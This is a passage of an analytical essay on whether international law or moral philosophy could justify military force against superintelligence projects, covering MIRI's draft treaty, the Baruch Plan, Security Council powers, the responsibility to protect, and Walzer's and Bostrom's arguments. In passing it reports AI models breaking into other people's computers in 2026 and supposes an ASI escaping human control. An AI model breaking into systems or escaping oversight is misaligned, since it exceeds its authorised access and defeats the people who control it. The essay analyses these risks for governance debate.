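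Amending the UN Charter would be a more straightforward way to bind states that refuse to join a treaty. Under Article 108, an amendment applies to every UN member once two-thirds of them have ratified it, including the five permanent members of the Security Council. States enlarged the Council this way in 1965. An amendment that permitted force against ASI projects would cover North Korea even if North Korea voted against it. The coalition would need Russia, France and Britain as well as the United States and China. But if those five agreed, authorizing a particular strike through the Council would be easier than amending the Charter.

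Near-universal membership would also make force less necessary. MIRI notes that American companies design most advanced AI chips, that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the processors, and that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to produce them. If the countries that control this supply chain were all members, an outsider would have great trouble getting new chips, and its old ones would slowly wear out. If, say, Russia and India stayed out with large stocks of chips, the coalition would have more need of force, but its claim to a new custom would be far less convincing.

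### The Baruch Plan

Governments have discussed something like Article XII before. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines. States that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment, and there would be "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". Once the system was working, the United States would stop making atomic bombs and dispose of the ones it had.

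Within days, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order: states would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones, all of them American, and discuss controls later. It also refused to give up the veto. In December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still needed Soviet agreement, which never came, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

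Historians disagree about why the Baruch Plan failed. Stalin wanted a bomb and might have rejected any offer. The plan also asked him to open his country to foreign inspectors while the Americans kept their monopoly on the bomb until the last stage. And it would have let the UN, where the Soviet Union was usually outvoted, decide on punishments against the Soviets. Dean Acheson, who had overseen an earlier version without the punishments, later wrote that Moscow could only see the punishments as an attempt to turn the UN into an alliance supporting an American threat of war.

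MIRI's draft avoids part of this problem. Nobody has an ASI yet, so no country would keep one while others gave theirs up, and the United States and China would stop at the same time. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Aaron Scher adds that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage over its opponents, whereas a misaligned ASI would kill its owner too. This makes the bargain better for everyone who accepts his point, but a government that expects to control its ASI would still want one, much as Stalin wanted the bomb.

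Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for everyone in nuclear matters, but MIRI's draft gives the United States and China a veto over the Council's decisions and also lets any member use force without a Council decision. That should please the two superpowers, which need to agree first. Russia's position would be roughly that of the Soviet Union in 1946, facing punishment by its rivals with no vote on the body that reviews the punishment.

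### Enforcement in other treaties and proposals

After the Baruch Plan failed, states wrote arms control treaties with much milder enforcement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty contains no penalties. If the International Atomic Energy Agency finds that a member has broken its safeguards, the agency can cut off technical assistance and report the case to the Security Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a violator can lose its voting rights. If a violation seriously damages the convention's purpose, members can recommend collective measures "in conformity with international law", and they take the gravest cases to the UN. Scher and colleagues borrowed much of this procedure for disputes between members, but their Article XII omits that reference to international law.

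In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed several sites in Syria after it used chemical weapons in breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it had joined. Britain justified the strikes as humanitarian intervention. None of the three claimed that the convention authorized them.

Most recent proposals for AI stay closer to this tradition than MIRI's does. Finke finds that writers on AI agreements generally expect violations to lead to sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues for limits on frontier AI that governments can verify, report on and have independently audited. Andrea Miotti of the campaign group ControlAI, who wants a worldwide ban, proposes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the United States and its allies begin with bilateral agreements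 and "prevent and deter" the development of superintelligence everywhere. A bilateral agreement binds only two states, so it would be an even weaker legal basis for force against third countries than MIRI's draft. A bill that the British MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026 would ban superintelligence at home and require Britain to promote an international ban.

One alternative to MIRI's plan would begin with middle powers instead of the superpowers. These are countries that can neither win a race to ASI nor make the superpowers stop. Members would restrict trade in AI hardware and software with anyone outside the agreement. As an outsider's research became more dangerous, they would add sanctions and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as an imminent threat "tantamount to an armed attack" and claim a right of self-defense. The agreement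 would take effect once its members had 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population.

A coalition that starts without the United States and China has a political advantage, because it doesn't have to wait for them. But until they joined, they would be the outsiders, and they are the two states whose acceptance a new rule of customary international law would need most. A coalition with a fifth of the world's people also can't plausibly claim to speak for the international community. The trade restrictions are much easier to justify legally, since countries are generally free to refuse to sell each other chips unless they have promised otherwise in a trade agreement.

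The least violent idea for enforcement is for members to install hardware that other members can disable. Scher and colleagues mention kill switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's chip clusters, and chips that stop working unless several members keep renewing their licenses. Finke describes a similar system in which members hold the keys to each other's AI infrastructure. If a member cheated, or withdrew but kept its chips, the others could disable them without a military strike, using a mechanism that the member had agreed to when it installed it. However, Finke assumes in the rest of the analysis that members will not have such keys. A state outside the agreement that makes its own chips would also have no reason to install these controls.

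## Could the Security Council or the responsibility to protect authorize enforcement for all humanity?

The UN Security Council can authorize force against a state that has attacked nobody and doesn't consent. Almost every state accepted this power when it joined the UN, so the target need not have signed any other treaty. This is in principle the most promising legal route to a strike on an ASI project, but the United States and China can each veto it. Anyone who wants the Council to act for all humanity might also appeal to the responsibility to protect (R2P), a 2005 UN commitment to protect people from mass atrocities.

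### The steps of Chapter VII

A government that wanted the Council to stop an ASI project would ask it to do the following:

1. Under Article 39 of the Charter, find that the project is a threat to the peace.
2. Under Article 40, call for provisional measures if they would help, for instance a pause in training while the Council examines the evidence.
3. Under Article 41, order measures short of force, such as a ban on selling chips to the state where the project is located.
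4. Under Article 42, authorize force if it considers those measures inadequate. The UN has no army, so the Council usually permits willing states to use "all necessary means", as it did in 1990 against Iraq's occupation of Kuwait.

The Council can authorize force without an attack or even an imminent danger. It doesn't have to try sanctions first either, because Article 42 also applies if it considers that they "would be inadequate". It could therefore authorize bombing a half-built data center, which the law of self-defense almost never permits. The High-Level Panel of 2004 had this power in mind when it told states to bring distant dangers to the Council.

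The Charter is less clear about sabotage by computer. *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026), by the independent organization Security Council Report, explains that Article 41 lets the Council interrupt "means of communication", which could cover digital networks, but that Article 42 mentions only air, sea and land forces. Some lawyers read Article 42 more broadly in light of its purpose. They seem right, since it would be odd if the Council could authorize missiles against a data center but not the gentler step of corrupting a training run there.

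### What the Council has called a threat to the peace

The Council has used these powers against weapons programs before. In April 1991, after the war over Kuwait, resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and never to develop nuclear weapons. UN inspectors worked in Iraq for more than seven years. In 1996 they supervised the demolition of Al Hakam, an anthrax factory that Iraq had passed off as an animal feed plant. This is a good precedent for ordering a state to dismantle a facility that also has peaceful uses. But Iraq had invaded a neighbor and lost a war, and it accepted the resolution as a condition of the ceasefire.

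In Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, the Security Council declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to the peace, without singling out any state. It ordered every state to pass laws against private groups making or acquiring these weapons. The Council could do something similar for AI companies and large training runs. But the resolution did not authorize force, and Britain assured other governments beforehand that any use of force would need a new decision.

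Ebola is the best precedent for a danger that nobody intends. In September 2014, resolution 2177 called the outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although no one had attacked anyone. An escaped superintelligence would also cross borders without any government commanding it. But the Council responded to Ebola by asking for doctors, supplies and an end to travel bans, and did not authorize force. Even a larger danger may not be declared a threat to peace. COVID-19 had killed far more people by July 2020, when the Council said only that it was "likely to endanger" international peace.

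The Council could lawfully combine these models. It could declare the uncontrolled development of ASI anywhere a threat to the peace. It could then order all states to ban training runs above a certain size, send inspectors to a state suspected of breaking the ban, and authorize force if that state refused to let them in. These orders would bind even states that had never joined an AI treaty. The resolution would have to specify who may use force, against what, and until when, to avoid another dispute like the one over Iraq.

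Some governments would object that the Council was making laws for the whole world. In 2024, Egypt told the Council that it should not act as "a legislative body" on cyber threats, because all states must take part in setting general rules. The complaint is politically reasonable, but the Council can impose general rules when its members agree, as it did in Resolution 1540.

According to Security Council Report, a finding under Article 39 is fundamentally political. The Council would not have to prove that a project had any particular chance of killing everyone. It must respect the Charter's purposes and principles, and the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said in 1995 that the Council is not above the law, but no court routinely reviews its decisions. This freedom makes a strike easier to authorize, but a finding would show only that enough governments had called the project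 dangerous.

### The veto

A permanent member can veto a finding that a project on its own territory threatens the peace. The Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it acts under Chapter VII. The United States could therefore vote on whether OpenAI threatens the peace, and China on whether DeepSeek does. Britain and France also have laboratories to protect, Google DeepMind and Mistral respectively. A permanent member could also veto action against a project in a friendly country, so an American company's data center in the Persian Gulf would probably be as safe from Council enforcement as one in Texas.

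The Council's handling of cyberattacks gives some idea of what to expect. In 2020 Georgia reported a cyberattack on its government, courts and media. According to Security Council Report, members discussed it behind closed doors under "any other business". Estonia, Britain and the United States then told the press that Russian military intelligence was responsible. Russia denied it, and the Council took no formal action.

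If a veto blocks the Council, the General Assembly can recommend action under its Uniting for Peace resolution of 1950, but it can't order anything. The resolution also mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and a training run would be at most a threat to the peace.

The Security Council veto exists partly to keep the UN out of wars with great powers. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto for atomic energy, but abolishing it for ASI would not make such a war less dangerous, because China, for example, would still have its missiles after losing a vote.

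The Council could still be useful against a holdout. If the United States and China had halted their own projects and North Korea was building a large data center, Washington and Beijing would both have good reason to support sanctions and perhaps force. The Council repeatedly sanctioned North Korea between 2006 and 2017 with Russian and Chinese votes. But in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions, so even an agreement among all five permanent members may not last.

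### What the Council has done about AI

So far the Council has mostly discussed AI without acting on it. At its first meeting on AI in July 2023, China said the technology should not become a "runaway horse". By March 2026, Security Council Report counted only one formal text specifically about technology, a 2024 statement promising to take scientific advances into account more systematically. Four members issued a joint statement on AI in December 2025, but the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that the statement took no position on how to govern AI.

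On September 23, 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council, and both warned that humans could lose control of AI. Amodei said that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, called the dangers "real and imminent" and warned of an "unprecedented threat", according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

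Bengio's words come close to what the Council would have to find under Article 39, but a briefing has no legal effect. The executives also proposed much milder measures than those Chapter VII allows. Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’* reports that Amodei proposed a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, ways for states to verify each other's commitments, common tests for loss of control, and a system for reporting incidents. These steps would help the Council later, because it can hardly judge a project without measurements of it.

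The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, disagreed. The American representative opposed global governance of AI, while China's called for restrictions and close cooperation, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States was well ahead and intended to stay ahead. China's call for restrictions is weak evidence that it would accept enforcement, because it is easy to support limits in general while a rival is ahead, and China has not offered to let the Council shut down a Chinese laboratory.

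The wider UN is divided too. In November a General Assembly committee approved a Russian resolution that called for broader access to AI and warned against a few states and companies monopolizing it. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews. Many of the 79 governments would probably see a ban on large training runs as a way to keep them behind. Their opposition could matter in the Security Council, because a Chapter VII resolution needs votes from some of its elected members.

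Latvia made AI the main theme of its Council presidency in November 2026. Its ambassador said the Council intended to leave global rules for AI to the General Assembly. But Latvia and Greece set up an informal group of experts on emerging threats, according to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*. At a debate on November 24, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and an international framework with "credible and independent oversight", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports.

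The Council can probably manage no more than an informal group on AI for now. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 study from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, concludes that the permanent members lack the consensus to create a formal body on AI. It also finds that the Council has hardly worked out what AI means for findings under Article 39. The Council's members are used to identifiable attackers, but with AI they would have to deal with private companies and systems that outsiders can't observe.

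Talks between Washington and Beijing may matter more. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold regular talks on what the Americans call "super intelligence" and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that they scheduled the next round for November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

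Analysts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggest that the channel might cover an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The two governments would still have to agree on a threshold. Another analyst, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the summit's modest results might already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows. Still, if the two veto powers learned to trust each other's incident reports, they would be much more likely to agree on what had happened if an AI did escape.

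### The responsibility to protect

After the genocide in Rwanda and NATO's war over Kosovo, Canada set up an international commission on when outsiders may intervene to protect people whose government harms or fails them. Its 2001 report, *The Responsibility to Protect*, argued that sovereignty includes a duty to protect one's people, and that other states must step in if a government doesn't fulfill it. The report limited military intervention to cases of large-scale loss of life, "actual or apprehended, with genocidal intent or not", caused by deliberate action, neglect or inability to act. These cases could include natural and environmental catastrophes. Intervention also had to be a last resort, with proportionate means, the right intention and reasonable prospects of success.

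This wording suits the case for strikes well, because "apprehended" covers deaths that haven't happened yet, intent isn't necessary, and "neglect" would describe a government that lets a reckless company carry on. But the commission wanted clear evidence before any preventive action. It also thought the condition of reasonable prospects would probably rule out military action against any permanent member of the Security Council, because the war could do more harm than the intervention prevented. Even the commission's most generous standard would therefore probably not allow strikes on American or Chinese projects.

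Governments adopted a much narrower version at the UN's World Summit in 2005. In paragraph 138 of the summit's Outcome document, each state accepts a responsibility to protect its population from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. In paragraph 139, states say they are prepared to act collectively through the Security Council, case by case, if peaceful means are inadequate and a government is "manifestly failing" to protect its people from these crimes. The text leaves out neglect and natural catastrophes. It isn't a treaty and gives the Council no new powers.

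The main test of the responsibility to protect came in Libya in March 2011, when Muammar Gaddafi's forces were approaching the rebel-held city of Benghazi. The Council authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, with Russia, China, Germany, India and Brazil abstaining. NATO and its partners bombed for about seven months, until the rebels had won and killed Gaddafi. The intervention may well have prevented a massacre, but Russia and China complained that NATO had overthrown a government under a mandate to protect civilians. That October they vetoed a resolution on Syria, and Russia cited Libya as a reason.

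Any request to bomb an ASI project would raise the same suspicion. The first strike might be on a data center, the next on the power stations that supply it, and a later one on the ministry that ordered its construction. A state asked to give up its project peacefully might also think of Libya, where Gaddafi agreed to abandon his nuclear weapons program in 2003. North Korea said in 2011 that this had left him open to attack.

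### Does extinction by accident fit any of the four crimes?

Accidental extinction doesn't fit the definition of genocide, which requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such. A developer who loses control of an AI doesn't intend to destroy any group, even if every group dies. War crimes require an armed conflict. Ethnic cleansing, which no treaty defines separately, means driving a group out of an area by force or fear.

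Of the crimes covered by the responsibility to protect, crimes against humanity come closest to describing human extinction caused by superintelligence, because they include extermination. But under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, the killing must be part of a widespread or systematic attack directed against civilians, and the attack must follow a state's or organization's policy. A laboratory trying to build a useful product has no policy of attacking civilians.

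An advocate could reply that people intend what they know will happen. The Rome Statute partly supports this, since under it a person intends a result if they are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. An executive who released a model while sure that it would kill everyone might meet that part of the definition. One who thought the chance was 10% would be extremely reckless, but the statute generally requires more than recklessness. The argument would apply to almost no developers, since most believe that their next model won't kill anyone.

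The threat of domination by a rival fits the responsibility to protect better. A government that planned to use an obedient ASI to exterminate or expel a population would be preparing one of the four crimes that states promised in 2005 to help prevent. But wanting to be more powerful than one's rivals is not one of those crimes.

Governments have refused to extend R2P to deadly neglect. In May 2008, Cyclone Nargis left about 138,000 people dead or missing in Myanmar, whose military rulers held up foreign aid. Bernard Kouchner, France's foreign minister, suggested invoking R2P to deliver aid without the rulers' consent. China and others objected, and the Council did not authorize it. In 2009, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon warned that extending R2P to climate change or natural disasters would "stretch the concept beyond recognition". R2P is even harder to extend to an AI project that hasn't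 yet harmed anyone.

### Proposals to extend the model

Several scholars have wanted to apply the idea behind R2P to other dangers. In "A Duty to Prevent" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2004), Lee Feinstein and Anne-Marie Slaughter proposed a collective duty to prevent governments that rule closed societies without internal checks from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. States would act early, mostly by peaceful means, and use force only as a last resort. They would ask the Security Council first, then a regional organization, and consider acting alone or in an informal coalition only after trying both in good faith.

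Their proposal suits the fear that a dictator will use ASI to dominate other countries, but it is a poor fit for loss of control, because elections don't make a model controllable. Most of the leading AI companies are in the United States, which has courts, a free press and a Congress that can investigate them, and their models still broke into other people's computers in 2026. A duty to prevent uncontrolled ASI would have to depend on how a project is run and what it is building, whatever kind of government its country has. The proposal's last step is also dangerous, because if a coalition may act once the Council has refused, governments may come to treat asking the Council as a formality.

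In "Ecological Intervention" (2007), the political theorist Robyn Eckersley considered the use of force against environmental destruction. She thought the case was strongest for emergencies that cross borders and threaten public safety, such as Chernobyl, and weaker when a state destroys species or ecosystems within its own territory. A dangerous training run belongs in the first category, since people in other countries would die and couldn't protect themselves.

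If a government insisted on running a reactor that the International Atomic Energy Agency said would explode within days, many people would want the Security Council to authorize soldiers to shut it down, and the Council could lawfully do so. No comparable agency exists for ASI projects, and researchers disagree about the danger. Creating a body that could test models and whose findings governments trusted would strengthen the case for authorizing force more than any new doctrine would.

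The legal scholar Craig Martin is much more worried about where such arguments lead. In "Atmospheric Intervention?" (2020), he predicted that as the climate crisis gets worse, governments will feel pressure to loosen the rules on the use of force so that they can act against states whose emissions or policies endanger everyone. He feared that looser rules would bring more wars, including wars that governments wanted for other reasons.

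Martin's warning applies at least as well to AI. A state's emissions are fairly easy to estimate, while the danger of an unfinished model is mostly a matter of opinion, so a government looking for an excuse to use force could find one more easily. Someone who expects extinction within five years may answer that such abuse matters only if humanity survives. But if fear of ASI justified force without the Council's approval, governments could soon demand the same exception for climate change, engineered viruses and anything else they said might kill everyone.

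### Buchanan and Keohane's scheme

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane tried to design institutions that could permit preventive force without inviting this abuse. In "The Preventive Use of Force" (2004), they argued that such force can be morally justified to prevent sudden and massive violations of basic human rights, but that no government should judge its own case. They therefore wanted accountability before and after an attack.

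Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, a state that wanted to attack would first have to present its evidence to other states and agree that they would hold it responsible. Afterwards, an impartial commission would investigate whether the state's claims were true and its use of force proportionate. If not, the state would face penalties, such as paying for the damage. Buchanan and Keohane discussed keeping the Security Council's veto, removing it for these decisions, or letting a coalition of democratic states decide if the Council was deadlocked.

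This would be much better than MIRI's Article XII, which lets each member attack first and gives the United States and China a veto over the review. It would also make governments more careful. Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States showed the Council satellite photographs and recordings as proof of hidden weapons. After the invasion, American-led inspectors searched for more than a year and found no stockpiles, but the governments that had been wrong paid Iraq no compensation.

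Suppose Japan asks the Council to authorize a strike on a data center in another country. Under the scheme, Japan would have to show why it thinks this project could produce an uncontrollable ASI. Much of the evidence would probably come from spies or inside the company, and sharing it with fifteen governments could expose the sources or teach other builders how to build one. The builder would also have time to copy its model elsewhere. Japan would do better to raise the matter during construction, when there is no finished model to copy and the Council has months to test the evidence.

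The review afterwards is harder than it was for Iraq, where the question was whether the weapons existed. A commission could check whether the destroyed data center was as large as Japan had claimed and read whatever records survived, but it couldn't find out whether the model would have killed everyone. Condemning every strike whose necessity it couldn't confirm would stop honest governments from ever acting, while accepting sincere fear as a defense would make the review useless. The commission should instead judge whether Japan had presented its evidence honestly, and whether that evidence supported its estimate of the danger at the time.

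Penalties are another weak point, because powerful states can refuse to pay. After the ICJ ruled against the United States in *Nicaragua*, the United States vetoed a resolution calling on it to comply and never paid reparations. A government that wanted authorization could be required to deposit the money beforehand, and the commission would decide who receives it. A deposit would cover the loss of a data center worth a few billion dollars, but not the damage from a war.

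A coalition of democracies would get around Russian and Chinese vetoes, but it would have a different bias. It might well authorize force against a Chinese project, but it is very hard to imagine it doing so against an American one, even though an ASI that escaped from either would be just as deadly. China would see the coalition as a rival alliance choosing its targets. The coalition's members could make their judgment more credible by first opening their own data centers to the same commission and shutting down any project that failed its tests.

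## Does the risk of extinction override moral limits on war?

A government that failed to get the Security Council's approval might bomb an AI project anyway and claim the attack was morally justified. It would then need a moral argument for attacking people who had attacked nobody. Several philosophers think the threat of a bad enough disaster can override the ordinary limits on war. The best known of them, the American political theorist Michael Walzer, developed his view by thinking about Britain in 1940.

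### Supreme emergency

After France surrendered in June 1940, Britain could attack Germany itself only with bombers, which could hardly hit anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that of the planes recorded as having attacked their targets, only one in three had come within five miles of them. Britain began aiming at city centers in late 1940, and by 1942 it was aiming at working-class housing. Over the whole war, British raids killed about 300,000 Germans, most of them civilians.

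Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, calls the deliberate killing of civilians murder. He nevertheless thinks Britain was right to bomb German cities for a while because it faced a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. In such an emergency, the danger must be both unusually horrifying and close. Walzer thinks the danger of a Nazi victory was horrifying enough because it would have meant slavery and massacre on an incalculable scale. It was close enough from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942, when Hitler's armies were winning everywhere. After that, he argues, Britain should have stopped because it had the Soviet Union and the United States on its side and could win in other ways. Britain continued, and most of the German civilians it killed died after the emergency was over.

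Walzer thinks leaders who order the killing in such an emergency do what they have to do but are still guilty. He wishes Churchill had told the British openly about the wrongs done to ensure their survival. A leader who bombed an AI project might also never learn whether the strike had been necessary. Walzer makes a similar point about Britain, where a leader could gamble on the bombing, win the war, and still have killed all those people unnecessarily.

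The philosopher John Rawls accepted nearly the same exception. In *50 Years After Hiroshima*, Rawls (1995) wrote that Britain could "properly" have bombed Hamburg and Berlin while it stood alone, and he didn't add that its leaders would be guilty for doing so. He argued that Germany could not be allowed to win because of the place of constitutional democracy in European culture and the peculiar evil of Nazism. This exception fits poorly with the rest of his philosophy. Medina (2024) contrasts Rawls's Kantian theory of justice, which puts principles ahead of good results, with his view of supreme emergency, which depends on results.

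### From winning a war to starting one

Walzer's doctrine is about how to fight. According to *Even Dirtier Hands in War*, he requires that a state be the victim of aggression, be about to lose, and face a catastrophe if it does. Taken literally, the doctrine doesn't cover a country that is at peace and thinking of bombing a data center, because that country isn't the victim of aggression and isn't losing a war.

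An advocate of strikes can still argue that if a danger can be great enough to justify burning families in Hamburg, it can surely be great enough to justify the lesser wrong of destroying one building in a country at peace, after warning the people inside to leave. A similar argument from survival fails in law because Article 51 of the UN Charter makes the right to fight depend on an armed attack, but moral reasoning doesn't have to follow that rule.

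Walzer discusses a similar case. In the winter of 1939–40, Germany got much of its iron ore from Sweden through the Norwegian port of Narvik. Norway was neutral, so German ships were safe in its waters. Churchill wanted to mine those waters and told the Cabinet that small nations "must not tie our hands when we are fighting for their rights". Britain laid the mines on April 8, 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day.

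In Walzer's view, a real supreme emergency could have overridden Norway's rights, even though Norway had harmed nobody. But there was no emergency yet. Britain was only hoping to win sooner, not trying to avoid defeat, and it had greatly overestimated how much losing the ore would hurt Germany.

So Walzer's reasoning can justify force against a state that has attacked no one. Force is easier to justify against an AI builder than against Norway in one respect, because the builder is the source of the danger and Norway was a bystander. But a strike on a data center might start a war, whereas Britain and Germany were already fighting one.

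### Does superintelligence meet the two conditions?

Extinction meets the first condition more clearly than Walzer's own example, a Nazi victory. Many people would have survived that victory, and the regime might have fallen one day. Walzer calls the survival and freedom of political communities the highest values of international society, and an ASI that killed everyone would end every political community.

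Domination by a rival state is a harder case because the answer depends on what the rival would do. Rawls thought a democratic people might do better to accept defeat if the victor offered moderate terms. Walzer, too, thought Japan's "more ordinary sort of military expansion" was never the kind of threat Nazism posed. China would not meet the first condition if it used its ASI to dictate trade policy, but a government that planned to exterminate its enemies would.

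People disagree about the second condition. In the summer of 1940, anyone could see that the German army had reached the Channel, but we can only forecast whether ASI is close and whether it will kill everyone. If Paul Christiano is right that a disaster could well come within six months, the danger is about as close as the German threat to Britain was in 1940. It is not that close if the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert is right that the chance of a mass catastrophe by 2030 is 1% even with very fast progress.

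Walzer admits that he has no idea how likely a German victory was, and says only that the more certain it looked, the easier the bombing was to justify. By this reasoning, an advocate of strikes doesn't have to prove that everyone will die. But Walzer also says that if there is a reasonable chance of avoiding the disaster some other way, a leader must try that instead.

Walzer's argument about Hiroshima is even more awkward for the likely attackers. Defenders of the atomic bomb argued that it prevented an invasion that would have killed far more people. Walzer replied that the Americans themselves were going to invade, because they insisted on unconditional surrender, and that they could have tried to negotiate. No one can justify an attack by citing an emergency that they are creating and could end. The United States would be in much the same position if it bombed a Chinese data center because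 of the race between the two countries, without ever having offered to stop racing.

### Where is the threshold?

Most people think a surgeon may not kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Philosophers call the view that some acts are wrong even if they would have better results deontology. Absolutists say that such prohibitions never give way. Threshold deontologists say that you may break them when respecting them would cause enough harm. Rawls's position is close to this, and so is Walzer's, except that Walzer thinks whoever breaks the prohibition is still guilty.

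If a large enough harm can override moral limits on killing, any exact threshold seems arbitrary. For example, if you may kill one innocent person only to save at least 10,000, then killing someone to save 9,999 people is murder, and saving one more makes it permissible. This objection isn't devastating, because a threshold can exist even if nobody can say exactly where it is, just as heaps of sand exist even though nobody can say exactly how many grains make one. A toll of 8.3 billion deaths is above any threshold that anyone has seriously proposed.

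The uncertainty of the harm matters much more. One approach is to compare the threshold with the expected number of lives saved. Suppose a strike would kill 50 civilians and the threshold is 10,000 lives saved for each civilian killed. The strike would have to save 500,000 lives in expectation, which it would do if it lowered the chance of extinction by just 0.006 percentage points. A prohibition that looked very strict would then allow a strike on almost any suspicion.

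Another approach is to allow a strike only if it has a more than 50% chance of preventing a disaster above the threshold. This makes the prohibition strong again, arguably too strong. If a machine had a 30% chance of killing everyone and destroying it would kill one innocent person, very few people would want to leave it running.

The most plausible view is that the probability needed to justify killing should fall as the harm grows, but not to almost nothing, because people at the target would then have no real protection. For extinction, a reduction in risk of several percentage points seems like a reasonable minimum, given solid evidence, though the figure is a matter of judgment. This minimum would still rule out many strikes, because a single strike would remove only part of the total risk, and perhaps a small part if others kept building superintelligence.

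### Is extinction worse than the deaths it involves?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit thought the difference between 99% and 100% was much greater. The survivors of the first war could rebuild, and civilization might last for hundreds of millions of years, but extinction would prevent that.

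In *Existential risk prevention as global priority*, Nick Bostrom (2013) argued that on many theories of value, even small reductions in the risk of extinction have enormous expected value. If a billion people at a time live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives for a century, 10 million billion people will live in total. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

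Many philosophers reject the step from Parfit's comparison to this calculation. They say that people who never come into existence don't miss anything, so it's at least odd to count them as lives saved. But the argument for stopping an ASI doesn't depend on counting future generations, because if the danger is real, it will kill people who are alive now.

Counting future lives also makes the case for force less credible, because it leads to fanaticism, the view that a tiny chance of a vast benefit outweighs any ordinary harm. On Bostrom's figures, killing 50 million people would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. Even if the total risk from AI isn't tiny, as defenders of the argument usually reply, the reduction from one strike could well be. A better reply is to disregard very small probabilities or to limit what governments may do to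 living people for the sake of possible ones. With either restriction, though, the astronomical number of future lives does little to support a strike. Bostrom offers his principle of maximizing the chance of avoiding an existential disaster only as a rule of thumb, and accepts that there are other moral aims.

### Bostrom's case for preemption

Bostrom had set out the moral case for force two decades before the article in TIME. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, imagines that a laboratory has just developed a machine that can build almost anything atom by atom. People could easily use such machines to make tiny robots that copy themselves and destroy the biosphere, and defenses would take much longer to develop. Designs for the robots are already on the internet, and other laboratories will soon have the machine. He then reasons as follows:

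1. If the machines spread, someone will sooner or later release the robots.
2. States must therefore restrict the machines until defenses exist.
3. Most states will agree to this, and the others should first come under pressure to join.
4. If persuasion fails, the coalition must threaten or use force, even against a sovereign state that has attacked no one.

In his view, going ahead without regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression" because it endangers the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would. The force should be no greater than necessary, and it may be right to compensate the people of the country, most of whom will have had no say in what their leaders did. He also wanted the public to discuss all this in advance, because democracies find it hard to act on a danger before seeing it demonstrated, and a demonstration of this one might kill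 everyone.

Bostrom's example assumes two things that people dispute about AI, that failing to act would "with high probability" lead to catastrophe and that experts can predict this confidently. His argument is careful and would be hard to resist if both were true. But in the newest AI Impacts survey, the median answer for the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity was 10%. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's principle and still deny that it applies to AI.

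Bostrom didn't apply it to superintelligence either. Later in the same paper he recommends getting superintelligence early, because he thought we would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and it could help with other threats such as the robots. A coalition that took his advice in 2002 might have protected an ASI project from attack. Governments that bomb a technology to prevent extinction could easily destroy something that would have prevented it.

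### Singer's warning

Although Peter Singer is a utilitarian, he warned in *The Hinge of History* (2021) against making extinction humanity's overriding concern. He cited Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority), who had argued that this way of thinking makes every other problem seem almost insignificant and gives people a reason to do almost anything that improves our odds of survival. Singer pointed out that Marx never imagined a government terrorizing people in his name, but Lenin and Stalin used his vision of communism to justify their crimes. He recommended reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people who are alive today or soon will be.

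*Endgame Philosophy* objects that Bostrom's classification of risks puts some of the most violent events in history in a lesser category because humanity survived them. *Democratising Risk* argues that the most influential approach to studying existential risk can lead to conclusions that, from another perspective, increase the risk of catastrophe.

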